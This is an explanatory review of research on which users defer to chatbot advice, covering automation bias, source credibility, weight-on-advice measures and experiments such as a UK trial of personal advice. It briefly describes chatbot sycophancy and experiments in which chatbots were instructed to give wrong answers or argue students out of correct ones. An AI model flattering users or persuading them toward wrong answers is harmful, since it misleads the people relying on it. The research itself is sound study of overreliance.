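# Which users defer to conversational AI advice, and whether chatbots should adapt to vulnerable users

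## What deference to a chatbot is and how it is measured

Deference to a chatbot means adopting its answer or advice in place of one's own judgement, in belief or action. A chatbot here is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that converses in ordinary language. People ask chatbots about health, money, work and relationships, as well as factual questions, and they differ in how far they act on the replies. Psychologists were studying the same behaviour decades before chatbots existed, using simulated cockpits, research on police interviews and laboratory guessing games. Most of the terms used today come from that work.

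A woman is considering a second-hand car with an asking price of £6,000. Based on the photographs and mileage, she thinks it is worth closer to £5,000. She asks a chatbot, which tells her £6,000 is fair, and she pays it. She has deferred to the chatbot, and whether that was a mistake depends on what the car was worth. If it was worth £5,000, she accepted a wrong output, which is overreliance. If it was worth £6,000 and she had trusted her own estimate and walked away, she would have rejected a correct output, which is underreliance.

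Several other terms describe why she might have gone along. She may have meant to look up similar cars but stopped once she had an answer. This would be automation bias, the tendency to let an automated system's output replace one's own checking and search for information. She may also have assumed that the chatbot knew a lot about cars and had no stake in the sale. Such assumptions concern source credibility, which is how expert and trustworthy a listener takes a source to be, apart from what it says. If the chatbot remarked that the seller must have mentioned the new clutch, she may have come to remember that he had. Suggestibility is this tendency to take on what another party suggests or presses, including as memories. The chatbot may also have called the price fair because she had already written that she loved the car. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with,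 flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy.

### Origins of the concepts

In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called relying too much on automation "misuse" and relying on it too little "disuse". In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) trace the present terms to that work and stress that overreliance is a behaviour, not a feeling or an attitude. Someone who doubts a chatbot but copies its answer to save time has still relied on it.

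Kathleen Mosier and colleagues formally defined automation bias as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes this definition. The bias leads people to make omission errors, when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, when they follow a wrong instruction from the system.

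Mosier's collaborator Linda Skitka measured both kinds of error in an experiment described in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. In it, 80 undergraduates steered a simulated aircraft while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka warned these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges never did. The aid stayed silent on six of 100 events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of those instructions. The aided group still did better over the whole session, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with about 84. Aided students guessed that the aid caught about 81 per cent of events, when it caught 94, so their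 errors seem to come more from failing to check the instruments than from trusting the aid too much.

In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale students articles on four topics, varying only the source named at the end. When the source was one that most students trusted, a net 23.0 per cent of cases moved towards the article's position, compared with 6.6 per cent for a distrusted source. Scores on a factual quiz barely differed (84.0 against 81.5 per cent), so the source changed how far students accepted the article's position but had little effect on what they learned from it. The effect varied by topic. An article on atomic submarines moved a net 36 per cent when attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and a net zero when attributed to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, while an article on the future of cinemas was slightly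 more persuasive when attributed to a gossip columnist than to *Fortune* magazine. The main analysis included only 61 students, but presenting identical content under different names is still the way to isolate the effect of credibility.

The concept of suggestibility came to this field from police interviewing. The psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson built a test for it, which *Psychometric Properties of a German Online Version of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale* describes. The examiner reads out a story, in one version about a woman whose handbag is stolen on holiday in Spain, and asks the listener to recall it. The examiner then asks twenty questions, tells the listener that they made mistakes, however well they did, and asks all twenty again. "Yield" is the tendency to accept leading questions, and "shift" is the tendency to change answers after this criticism. In the model that Gudjonsson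 developed with Noel Clark, people give a suggestible response only if they are uncertain, trust the questioner and think they ought to be able to answer. Even then, as *Differences in Immediate and Delayed Suggestibility Among Children With Dyslexia and Controls* notes, they can resist by replying "don't know".

### Weight on advice

The standard laboratory method for measuring deference is the judge-advisor experiment, which *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* credits to Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley. A participant, the "judge", estimates some quantity, sees an estimate from an "advisor", and may then revise. The advisor can be a person, a group average or an algorithm. The usual score is:

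weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a participant guesses that a jar holds 40 coins. The advice is 80, and the participant settles on 70. The weight is (70 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 30/40 = 0.75. The weight is 0 if the participant ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it outright.

Most people give advice a weight well below 0.75. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 samples with 17,296 participants and found a mean weight of 0.39. If two estimates are independent and about equally good, averaging them (a weight of 0.5) usually gives the better answer, so the typical participant gives advice too little weight, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* reviews proposed explanations, including that people anchor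 on their first number and that they know their own reasons but not the advisor's.

The advisor's perceived quality had the largest effect on the weight people gave to advice. The weight was 0.32 when the description of the advisor suggested low quality, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested high quality. Age and gender had no detectable effect, but the age result provides little evidence about adolescents or older people, since only two of the studies included participants under 18 and only one included people aged 65 or over.

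Researchers usually score a move away from the advice as zero, the same as ignoring it, which raises the average. A mean score of 0.39 could come from everyone moving about two fifths of the way towards the advice, or from about two fifths of people adopting it fully while the rest kept their first estimates. The formula also needs a number and a first estimate, and people often go to a chatbot because they have neither.

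Ibrahim and colleagues develop this last point, arguing that a conversation with a chatbot has no single moment at which the user accepts or rejects advice, and that earlier turns may already have shaped how the user frames the problem. A user may also accept the chatbot's argument but reject its recommendation, and it is unclear whether that counts as reliance. Advice about a relationship may have no correct answer to score against. Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring outcomes instead, such as whether the user reached their goal, sometimes days or weeks later. This seems right for personal advice, though outcomes depend on luck as well as on the quality of the decision.

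### Following right advice and following wrong advice

A weight of 0.75 can be too low or too high, depending on the correct answer. The participant should have moved further if the jar held 80 coins, but the advice made the estimate worse if it held 40. Similarly, judging a person's habit of doing nearly everything a chatbot recommends requires separate figures for how often they follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice.

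In a hypothetical example, group A follows 90 per cent of right advice and 30 per cent of wrong advice, while group B follows 95 per cent and 70 per cent. The gap between the two rates, which shows how well each group separates right advice from wrong, is 60 percentage points for group A and only 25 for group B. If the chatbot is right 80 times in 100, group B follows 14 wrong answers and group A follows 6, although the difference in how often they follow the chatbot overall, 90 times against 78, looks modest.

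B's habit is sometimes better than A's. B does 5 points better than A when the advice is right and 40 points worse when it is wrong, so if missing a good answer is as bad as accepting a wrong one, B does better overall once the chatbot is right more than eight times in nine. Near-total deference to a very accurate source can be reasonable. It becomes dangerous when the source is inaccurate, or when a rare error does far more harm than an ordinary success does good.

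*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same distinction with signal detection theory, which separates how well someone tells two things apart from how ready they are to say yes. In the formulas, z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Discrimination is z(right advice followed) − z(wrong advice followed), about 1.8 for group A and 1.1 for group B. Readiness to accept advice is minus half the sum of the same two z values, about −0.4 for A and −1.1 for B. A more negative number means greater readiness.

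Berger and colleagues applied this to more than 41,000 decisions, in tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. They found that people who disagreed with an AI at first switched to its answer 34 per cent of the time when it was right and 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. People were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to change their answers, and since the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases, that reluctance lowered their accuracy. These systems mostly issued labels or probabilities and did not converse, so we can't infer from the figures how often people defer to chatbots, but they do show that overreliance is not people's usual error in every setting.

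An agreement rate cannot reveal any of this, because a person may agree with an AI simply by having reached the same answer alone. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that most now ask for an answer before the advice as well as after it. The informative cases are those in which the first answer and the advice conflict and one of them is right:

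| First answer | Advice | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct reliance on oneself |

Researchers disagree about how to score cases where the person's first answer, the advice and the final answer are all wrong. An older method counts them as overreliance, while a stricter one excludes them because the person might have been wrong without the advice. Raees and Papangelis also warn against using trust ratings as a substitute for measuring reliance, because people can express high trust in a system that merely agrees with them.

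*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI that examined both photographs and specifications. Some participants saw the two assessments separately. People followed the overall advice more when the assessments visibly agreed, although the researchers had arranged for the AI to be right 75 per cent of the time in either case. Participants followed more advice but did not get better at telling good advice from bad.

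### Exposure, susceptibility and consequence

How much a person stands to lose from bad advice depends on more than how easily they follow it. A simple product keeps the parts separate:

expected harm = times a person seeks advice × chance that the advice is bad × chance that the person follows it if it is bad × harm if they do

The first term, exposure, is how often a person or group seeks or receives chatbot advice. Susceptibility is how likely a person is to follow advice once it is given, and the part that matters most here is the chance of following bad advice. Consequence is how much harm results if that person acts on bad advice. The last term, the chance that the advice is bad, depends largely on the chatbot.

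Researchers who measure only hours of chatbot use can misjudge who is most at risk from bad advice. In a hypothetical example, two people each get bad advice 5 per cent of the time. One asks 40 questions a month, follows 30 per cent of the bad advice and loses 1 unit of wellbeing each time, for an expected monthly harm of 0.6 units. The other asks only 4 questions a month, but follows 60 per cent of the bad advice and loses 10 units each time. Their expected harm is 1.2 units, twice as much from a tenth of the use.

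Public health researchers have long divided risk in a similar way. *Who is worthy of protection?* (Gauffin, 2026) describes a model by Finn Diderichsen and colleagues in which social groups differ in their exposure to a hazard, their vulnerability once exposed, and the social and economic consequences of the resulting illness.

The product omits the benefit of good advice and the harm of rejecting it, so it is not enough to show that a person would be better off without the chatbot. Its terms can also be correlated. A distressed user who asks leading questions may get worse answers from a sycophantic model and be more likely to believe them, in which case multiplying two group averages would understate the harm.

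### What a study must show about a group

To show that one group is more susceptible to chatbot advice than another, a study needs a comparison group, the same advice for both groups, and a measure of whether people accept the advice or act on it. Many claims about vulnerable users lack at least one of these. The finding that lonely people use chatbots more is evidence that they are more exposed to chatbot advice, not that they are more likely to follow it. A report that one person was injured after following a chatbot's advice may show that the harm can be serious, but without a comparison it cannot show that similar people follow bad advice more often than others do.

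Ordinary chat logs rarely meet the requirement of equal advice, because people ask different questions and get different answers. Experimenters can fix the answers in advance. For example, *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) gave every participant three right and three wrong chatbot answers, which makes it possible to measure how often the same people follow right answers and how often they follow wrong ones.

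Researchers have to measure directly whether people accept or act on advice, because how much people like the advice is a poor proxy. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants preferred an AI's advice to a human's, but their charitable donations did not differ by adviser or from those of people who got no advice.

Differences in prior knowledge can also be mistaken for deference, because a group that knows less about a subject will give more wrong answers with or without a chatbot. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) therefore included a control condition without AI suggestions. When shown the same wrong AI labels on tutoring questions, experienced tutors answered wrongly 66.0 per cent of the time and lay participants 75.5 per cent. The two groups did not differ significantly in the control condition, which suggests that the gap came from how they responded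 to the labels rather than from what they already knew. The evidence is thin, because the gap only just reached statistical significance and a non-significant difference in the control condition does not establish that the groups were equal.

A study of mammogram reading by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives a cleaner contrast because its groups started with almost the same accuracy. When a supposed AI suggested the wrong category, inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent correct, and very experienced ones fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The larger fall is therefore hard to attribute to weaker initial skill. Researchers can also choose a task on which no group has an advantage. *Cognitive and Emotional Factors Influencing the Incorporation of Advice Into Decision Making* compared adults of different ages by having them count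 coins in jars, after a pilot study with people aged 19 to 89 had confirmed that the age groups began with similar knowledge.

### What "vulnerable" can mean

Writers on chatbots use "vulnerable" for at least three different things. Two of these are a fixed or slow-changing trait, such as a lasting intellectual disability or a stable disposition to trust, and a temporary state. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* cites experiments in which making people anxious beforehand increased their advice-taking, apparently by lowering their self-esteem; gratitude also increased it and anger reduced it. How easily a person is swayed may therefore change within days.

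Vulnerability can also come from the situation and the design of the product. Gudjonsson's test puts pressure on people by telling them they have made mistakes, and the car-price experiment made people more compliant by changing what was on the screen. This fits Gauffin's account of the public health model, in which vulnerability is susceptibility combined with the capacity to respond, and social conditions affect both. For example, a user who can call a friend or afford a doctor can recover from advice that would badly hurt someone who can do neither.

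These meanings overlap in any real person, but they call for different remedies. A label on someone's account might suit a lasting trait, but it would soon be out of date for a passing state. If the chatbot's design makes people defer, its developer can change it for everyone without first working out who is vulnerable.

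## Automation bias: accepting an answer without checking it

A tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord can keep £800 of her deposit to repaint the flat, and it answers that he can. She may or may not check this against her contract or a government website before giving up the money or asking for it back. Automation bias affects whether she checks, but each of the other steps can also go wrong.

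A user has to recognise that she does not know something before she asks about it, and access to a chatbot seems to weaken that recognition. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, because their chatbot nearly always got these wrong. In the first of five experiments, participants chose to answer "I don't know" on 36 per cent of questions when working alone and on 6 per cent when they could consult the chatbot. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent.

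People mostly ask chatbots about things they do not already know, as Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, so they are badly placed to notice a mistake in the reply.

The next step is deciding whether to check. A check is worth making when:

chance the answer is wrong × chance a check reveals it × cost of acting on the error > cost of checking

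If the tenant thinks the chatbot is wrong one time in ten, and that a search would catch half of its errors, checking is worth £40 to her (0.1 × 0.5 × £800), which justifies ten minutes of reading. Checking an answer about which of two films came out first is worth almost nothing. Accepting an answer unchecked is therefore often sensible, but it becomes a mistake when people misjudge the chance of an error or apply the same habit to every question.

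Finally, she accepts the answer or overrides it. She can make a mistake by accepting a wrong answer, rejecting a right one, or replacing a wrong one with another wrong answer.

### Right and wrong answers to the same puzzles

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with a total of 1,372 participants and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants solved seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that comes to mind first is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the tempting answer is 10 cents.

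A chatbot running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, appeared beside the puzzles, and participants could use or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. In Study 1, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 did not.

| Study 1 | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved correctly | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
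| Puzzles on which people consulted it | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Followed its answer after consulting it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |

The 79.8 per cent figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because people often reach the same wrong answers unaided and Shaw and Nave did not ask participants for an answer before they consulted it. The fall in accuracy is a better measure. Accuracy was 14.3 percentage points lower with a faulty chatbot than with none, even though participants consulted it on only about half of the puzzles. If having the chatbot available made no difference on the other puzzles, consulting it lowered accuracy by about 27 points (14.3 / 0.528). By the same calculation, consulting a chatbot that was right raised accuracy by about 46 points.

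People therefore did slightly better with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, getting about 51 per cent of puzzles right compared with 46 per cent without it. This result depends on the kind of error, because a chatbot that makes mistakes people would not make themselves has more chances to turn a right answer into a wrong one.

People with the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77.0 out of 100 compared with 65.3 for those without it, and their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of faulty answers rose. In Study 3, which asked about confidence after every puzzle, people were as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. Marcoccia and colleagues found a larger increase, from about 30 to 76, with a chatbot that was nearly always wrong. Doubt normally prompts people to check an answer, and consulting a chatbot seems to remove much of that doubt.

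Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with "offloading", which means handing over part of a task but continuing to think. Across the three experiments, they classified 73.2 per cent of consultations with a faulty chatbot as surrender because participants gave its answer. Participants rejected the answer and solved the puzzle in 19.7 per cent of consultations, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in 7.1 per cent. Shaw and Nave based this classification on final answers, so "surrender" also includes people who considered the explanation carefully and found it convincing.

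Study 2 gave 228 of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit cut accuracy without the chatbot from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent, but it did not make people more likely to follow wrong answers (72.3 per cent with the limit, 74.6 without). It mainly made people who rejected a wrong answer less likely to find the right one. Under the limit, only 6.2 per cent of consultations with a faulty chatbot ended in a correct solution. Correct advice more than made up for the lost time. People who used the chatbot at least twice under the limit solved 71.3 per cent of puzzles when it was right and 12.1 per cent when it was wrong.

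### Rewards and feedback

In Study 3, 238 of 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the control group rejected 20.0 per cent. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2 per cent, compared with 87.6 per cent), so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

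Even so, wrong answers lowered the success rate of participants with rewards and feedback at least as much as that of the control group. Participants with rewards and feedback solved 64.2 per cent of puzzles without the chatbot and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong, a gap of about 19 points. In the control group the figures were 42.4 and 30.7 per cent, a gap of about 12 points. The treatment seems to have made people work harder at the puzzles in general. The gap may have widened by chance, since the figures without the chatbot come from one puzzle per participant, but there is no sign that it narrowed.

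Shaw and Nave combined rewards with feedback, so it is unclear which of them helped. Marcoccia and colleagues tested rewards alone. In their third main study, some participants won 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". Among people with access to the chatbot, the rewards reduced consultations from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six questions, raised accuracy from 11 to 16 per cent and increased "I don't know" answers from 2 to 8 per cent. People offered the same rewards without a chatbot got 27 per cent right and said "I don't know" 41 per cent of the time. The small payments closed only part of the gap between people with and without the chatbot, though larger ones might do more.

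In one experiment with 420 students, Jones and colleagues isolated the effect of feedback by telling only some students the correct answer after each reasoning question. About half of the 420 discussed the questions with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer. For each of these students, it argued for the right answer to either all or none of the first four questions. It then argued against an answer that the student had got right and felt about 95 per cent sure of.

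| Students the chatbot talked out of a correct answer | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| After four right answers | 67% | 38% |
| After four wrong answers | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the chatbot's past accuracy made no significant difference, so students did not learn from the conversations alone that it was unreliable. Feedback protected students from a chatbot that was always wrong, but it seems to have made them easier to mislead when the chatbot had been right before. This second effect matters for ordinary use because people who come to trust a usually accurate chatbot through feedback may accept its rare errors more readily. The groups were small, with about 50 students each, and most chatbots are not instructed to persuade.

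Other students in the experiment saw only a one-line statement of the supposedly correct answer. This changed the final answer of 17 per cent of them, compared with 42 per cent of those who had a conversation. Experiments with older automated aids, which mostly issued labels and warnings, may therefore understate how strongly a chatbot can sway people.

### Why some people never check

Yazan and colleagues tested whether easy access to other sources stops people from accepting a chatbot's answers without checking them. The 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time, and a button that opened a web search. Participants could also use any other source, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited.

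Most people either always checked or never did. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 visited none. The researchers modelled what led people to visit a website and found very large differences between participants and none between questions. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people checked. This makes sense, because the researchers had given right and wrong answers a similar structure and made sure that the links in both worked. With little in the answer to make them suspicious, people relied on their general opinion of chatbots, and those who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit a website.

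Afterwards, 115 participants said they checked answers under certain conditions, but only 54 had visited websites for some questions and not others. People who checked with another AI tool may account for part of the difference.

Checking did not reliably help either, since visiting a larger number of ordinary websites did not predict accuracy. People who tended to consult other AI tools did better overall, but they did no better on the questions where they used those tools more than usual, so the advantage may reflect the kind of person who seeks a second AI opinion. Participants also had trouble judging the chatbot's limits. Those who thought a question was too difficult for it rejected more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones.

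Yazan and colleagues also varied the chatbot's tone. Participants who got a warm version, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis, had about twice the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer as those who got the neutral version. The estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large, though it narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers interpret the result for wrong answers as warmth increasing overreliance, but warmth may make people readier to accept any answer. Only seven participants mentioned the tone when explaining how they had decided what to trust.

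### Decision-making style and AI literacy

Some people habitually leave decisions to others, which psychologists call buckpassing. In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) examined whether such people also leave decisions to a chatbot. The researchers asked 810 volunteers to judge ten statements about food as fact or myth, such as the myth that pregnant women should eat for two. Participants could click to see ChatGPT's verdict and click again for its explanation. Four of the ten verdicts were wrong.

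People with high buckpassing scores looked at the verdict for 33 per cent of statements, compared with 25 per cent for people with low scores. They also spent less time on the explanations. People who scored high on vigilance, the habit of gathering information thoroughly before deciding, spent longer. Both differences in reading time were small, about half a second per point on a 12-point scale, compared with an average of 14 seconds. The link between buckpassing and looking at verdicts weakened to borderline significance once the researchers adjusted for age, education, knowledge of nutrition and opinion of AI. Before that adjustment, the decision-making scores together explained only 0.6 per cent of the variation in who looked.

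Mei and colleagues conclude that buckpassers are more susceptible to wrong information from AI. Their results show only that buckpassers consult it somewhat more often, and accuracy did not differ significantly between decision-making styles. When the AI's verdict on a statement was wrong, participants who looked at it were right 23 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for those who did not look. But participants chose when to look, and they probably looked more often when they were unsure, so the verdict cannot explain the whole difference.

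People with more AI literacy, meaning knowledge of how AI works and where it fails, seem to use chatbots more and handle the chatbots' errors better. Among Yazan's participants, chatbot literacy had a correlation of 0.41 with frequency of use. Mei and colleagues also cite work by Araujo and colleagues in which people who knew more about AI and algorithms saw AI as fairer and more useful, so knowledge does not simply make people wary.

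When the chatbot was wrong, each additional standard deviation of AI literacy was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of a correct answer. Yet participants with higher literacy did not check answers significantly more often or agree with wrong ones significantly less often. They may have been better at picking the right option from those that remained after they rejected the chatbot's answer. The literacy scale measured self-reported familiarity with terms such as "token" and "hallucination", so we can't infer from these results that teaching people about AI would protect them.

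### How large and stable the trait effects are

Shaw and Nave measured trust in AI, need for cognition (how much a person seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking) and fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, assessed here with a two-minute test). The table gives the factor by which the odds of following the AI changed for each standard deviation a person scored above average. A factor above 1 means the odds increased.

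| Trait | Study 1: following a wrong answer | Study 2: following any answer | All studies: following a wrong answer instead of correcting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 3.5 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| Need for cognition | 0.7 (not significant) | 0.8 (not significant) | 0.5 |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.2 | 1.1 (not significant) | 0.4 |

Odds can make an effect look larger than it is. If someone would otherwise follow 80 per cent of wrong answers, multiplying the odds by 3.5 raises that to about 93 per cent.

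Trust is the most consistent predictor, but its causal role is uncertain. Shaw and Nave asked about trust after the puzzles, so people who had followed the chatbot may have reported more trust as a result. Yazan and colleagues also measured trust afterwards. Mei and colleagues asked beforehand how accurate people thought chatbots were, and those with a high opinion had only about 1.3 times the odds of looking at a verdict. This lower figure is a reason for caution, although it is not directly comparable with the others because looking at a verdict is different from following it.

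Among Yazan's participants, high trust raised accuracy when the chatbot was right and lowered it when the chatbot was wrong. It made no significant difference to overall accuracy across the six questions. Participants with high trust accepted advice more readily but were no better at judging it.

The results for intelligence are harder to interpret. The effect was strong in Study 1 and absent in Study 2, but the Study 2 measure combined right and wrong advice, so following more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones could cancel out. The pooled measure counted participants as correcting the chatbot only if they then solved the puzzle. Intelligent people are better at solving puzzles anyway, so part of their apparent resistance to the chatbot may be puzzle-solving skill.

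Need for cognition significantly predicted following the AI's advice only when data from the two studies were pooled, not in either study alone. But Jones and colleagues found that students who scored high on it resisted persuasion best, so a real but modest effect is plausible.

In Study 3, rewards and feedback roughly quadrupled the odds of rejecting a wrong answer, an effect comparable to that of a one-standard-deviation difference in trust. Because circumstances mattered about as much as personality, a personality profile would be a poor predictor of whether a particular user will accept a particular answer.

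### From puzzles to personal advice

None of these experiments asked people to make decisions about their own lives, and Shaw and Nave list everyday decisions and moral judgement among the areas that still need testing. People may well be more careful with personal advice. A wrong answer to a puzzle costs a participant a few cents at most, while the tenant could lose £800. She can also check the chatbot's answer against what she knows about the flat, the landlord and what they agreed, whereas someone solving a reasoning puzzle has no such private knowledge.

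Errors in personal advice are also harder to catch. A tenant can look up the law on deposits, but no website can settle whether she should leave her partner. She may not know for years whether she chose well, and a bad outcome may be due to luck rather than the advice. The chatbot also has only her account to work from. If she leaves out something important because she did not think it mattered, its answer may be wrong, and she is unlikely to notice why.

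The exact rates from the puzzle experiments are unlikely to apply to personal advice. Shaw and Nave's 80 per cent, for example, depends on wrong answers designed to be tempting. Fixed checking habits and inflated confidence are more likely to carry over, because they appeared in tasks as different as web searches and film trivia. A UK trial provides more direct evidence on whether people act on personal advice.

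## Source credibility: who trusts and acts on personal advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run in July 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The 2,302 adults who took part broadly matched the UK population. Most spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem of their own with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies or interests. Two to three weeks later, about 95 per cent of participants returned and said whether they had followed its advice.

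Among people who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6 per cent said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the control group. Even people who did not come for help, then, often report acting on a chatbot's suggestions. Part of the 16-point gap may exist because the chatbot gave advice much more often in the personal conversations, and someone who hears more suggestions is more likely to find one worth trying.

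Luettgau and colleagues randomly varied three of the chatbot's instructions: whether to emphasise safety, whether to suggest concrete steps and whether to use personal information. Only personal information reliably affected whether participants followed the advice. When the chatbot had a participant's demographic details, questionnaire scores and answers about the problem, 77.7 per cent followed its advice, compared with 73.6 per cent when it had none of these. The difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 8 percentage points. Personalised chatbots did not give more advice, so their advice may have suited people better. The researchers suggest that the effect could be larger with commercial chatbots, which may remember hundreds of conversations.

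People were most likely to follow the advice when their problem was of intermediate severity and least likely when they rated it very severe, although even then 62 per cent said they had followed it. People have little reason to act on a trivial problem, and a chatbot's suggestion may not be able to help with a very severe one, but the researchers did not test either explanation.

The researchers measured stakes separately, using an AI model to rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the main piece of advice was. Stakes had no reliable effect, though the estimate leaned slightly towards people following advice less when stakes were higher. People still followed high-stakes advice more than 60 per cent of the time, which is worrying if they are failing to take more care when a mistake would do more harm. Advice in the top category was so rare that the researchers left seven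 people out of their graph, so we can learn little from the trial about decisions such as whether to divorce.

The trial also cannot show how often people follow bad advice, because a second AI model screened every reply and replaced any it flagged as potentially harmful. The researchers later judged that 0.09 per cent of replies had been potentially harmful, and that without the screen 22 participants would have seen at least one. The trial therefore measured deference to mostly sound advice from one model, after one conversation, in a sample not recruited for any clinical condition. It relied on participants' own accounts, and some may have misremembered or said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

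The advice seems to have done participants no lasting good or harm. Those who discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse afterwards than those who discussed hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice improved more than people who did not, but this was equally true in the hobby group, so people who follow advice may already be ready to make changes.

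### Who followed more

Religious people, younger people and experienced chatbot users were more likely to say they had followed the advice. The table converts the trial's estimates to odds ratios, adjusted for the other characteristics and for severity and stakes.

| Characteristic | Odds of following multiplied by | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Religious, compared with not religious | 1.63 | 1.31 to 2.03 |
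| Each step up in age bracket | 0.92 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Each step up in chatbot experience | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.20 |
| Education | No reliable effect | – |
| Gender | No reliable effect | – |

These differences are modest. With an overall rate of about 76 per cent, the figure for religion corresponds to a rate of roughly 80 per cent among religious participants and 71 per cent among the rest. For two people four age brackets apart, the rate would be about 78 per cent for the younger and 73 per cent for the older. The intervals for age and experience barely exclude the possibility of no effect.

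Luettgau and colleagues do not know what explains the differences. Some groups may bring problems that are easier to act on, describe them in ways that draw out better advice, or have a more favourable attitude to AI. Some may also be more willing to report that they followed the advice. Researchers could check this by seeing whether the same groups also reported following hobby advice more often, but the analysis covered only people who had discussed personal problems.

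The result for experience matters most for estimating risk because it suggests that people who use chatbots more are also more likely to follow their advice. Experience may not be the cause, though, since people who found chatbot advice useful have more reason to keep asking for it and following it.

Participants in the donation experiment, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, also answered 12 items from the Epistemic Trust, Mistrust and Credulity Questionnaire, which is meant to measure trustfulness directly. Epistemic trust is a willingness to treat what other people say as reliable and relevant to oneself, and credulity is a failure to be selective about whom to believe. One would expect traits like these to predict deference, but the paper reports no results from the questionnaire.

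Jones and colleagues used a different questionnaire, the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale, in three of their experiments with chatbots that argued for assigned answers. For each standard deviation a person scored above average, chatbots changed their answers about 4 percentage points more often. The relationship was weak and inconsistent within each experiment and was reliable only when the researchers pooled all three. Students who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more accurately in those subjects but were no better at resisting the chatbot.

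### Why chatbots seem credible

The students in Hovland and Weiss's experiment already had opinions about Oppenheimer and *Pravda*. Someone who asks a chatbot about a troubled friendship may have only the reply and a general opinion of chatbots to judge it by. Several features of the reply can make the chatbot seem credible.

One explanation is that chatbots seem expert because they write a lot and give reasons. In the donation experiment, the AI adviser wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 64.5 for human advisers, and justified its recommendations far more often. In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues had people discuss reasoning questions with either GPT-5 or another participant, without telling them which. When the adviser disagreed with them on the first question, people adopted the chatbot's answer 83 per cent of the time and the human's 50 per cent.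 The chatbot had no track record at that point, but its messages were about four times as long, and it used mathematics in 59 per cent of conversations, compared with 13 per cent for human advisers.

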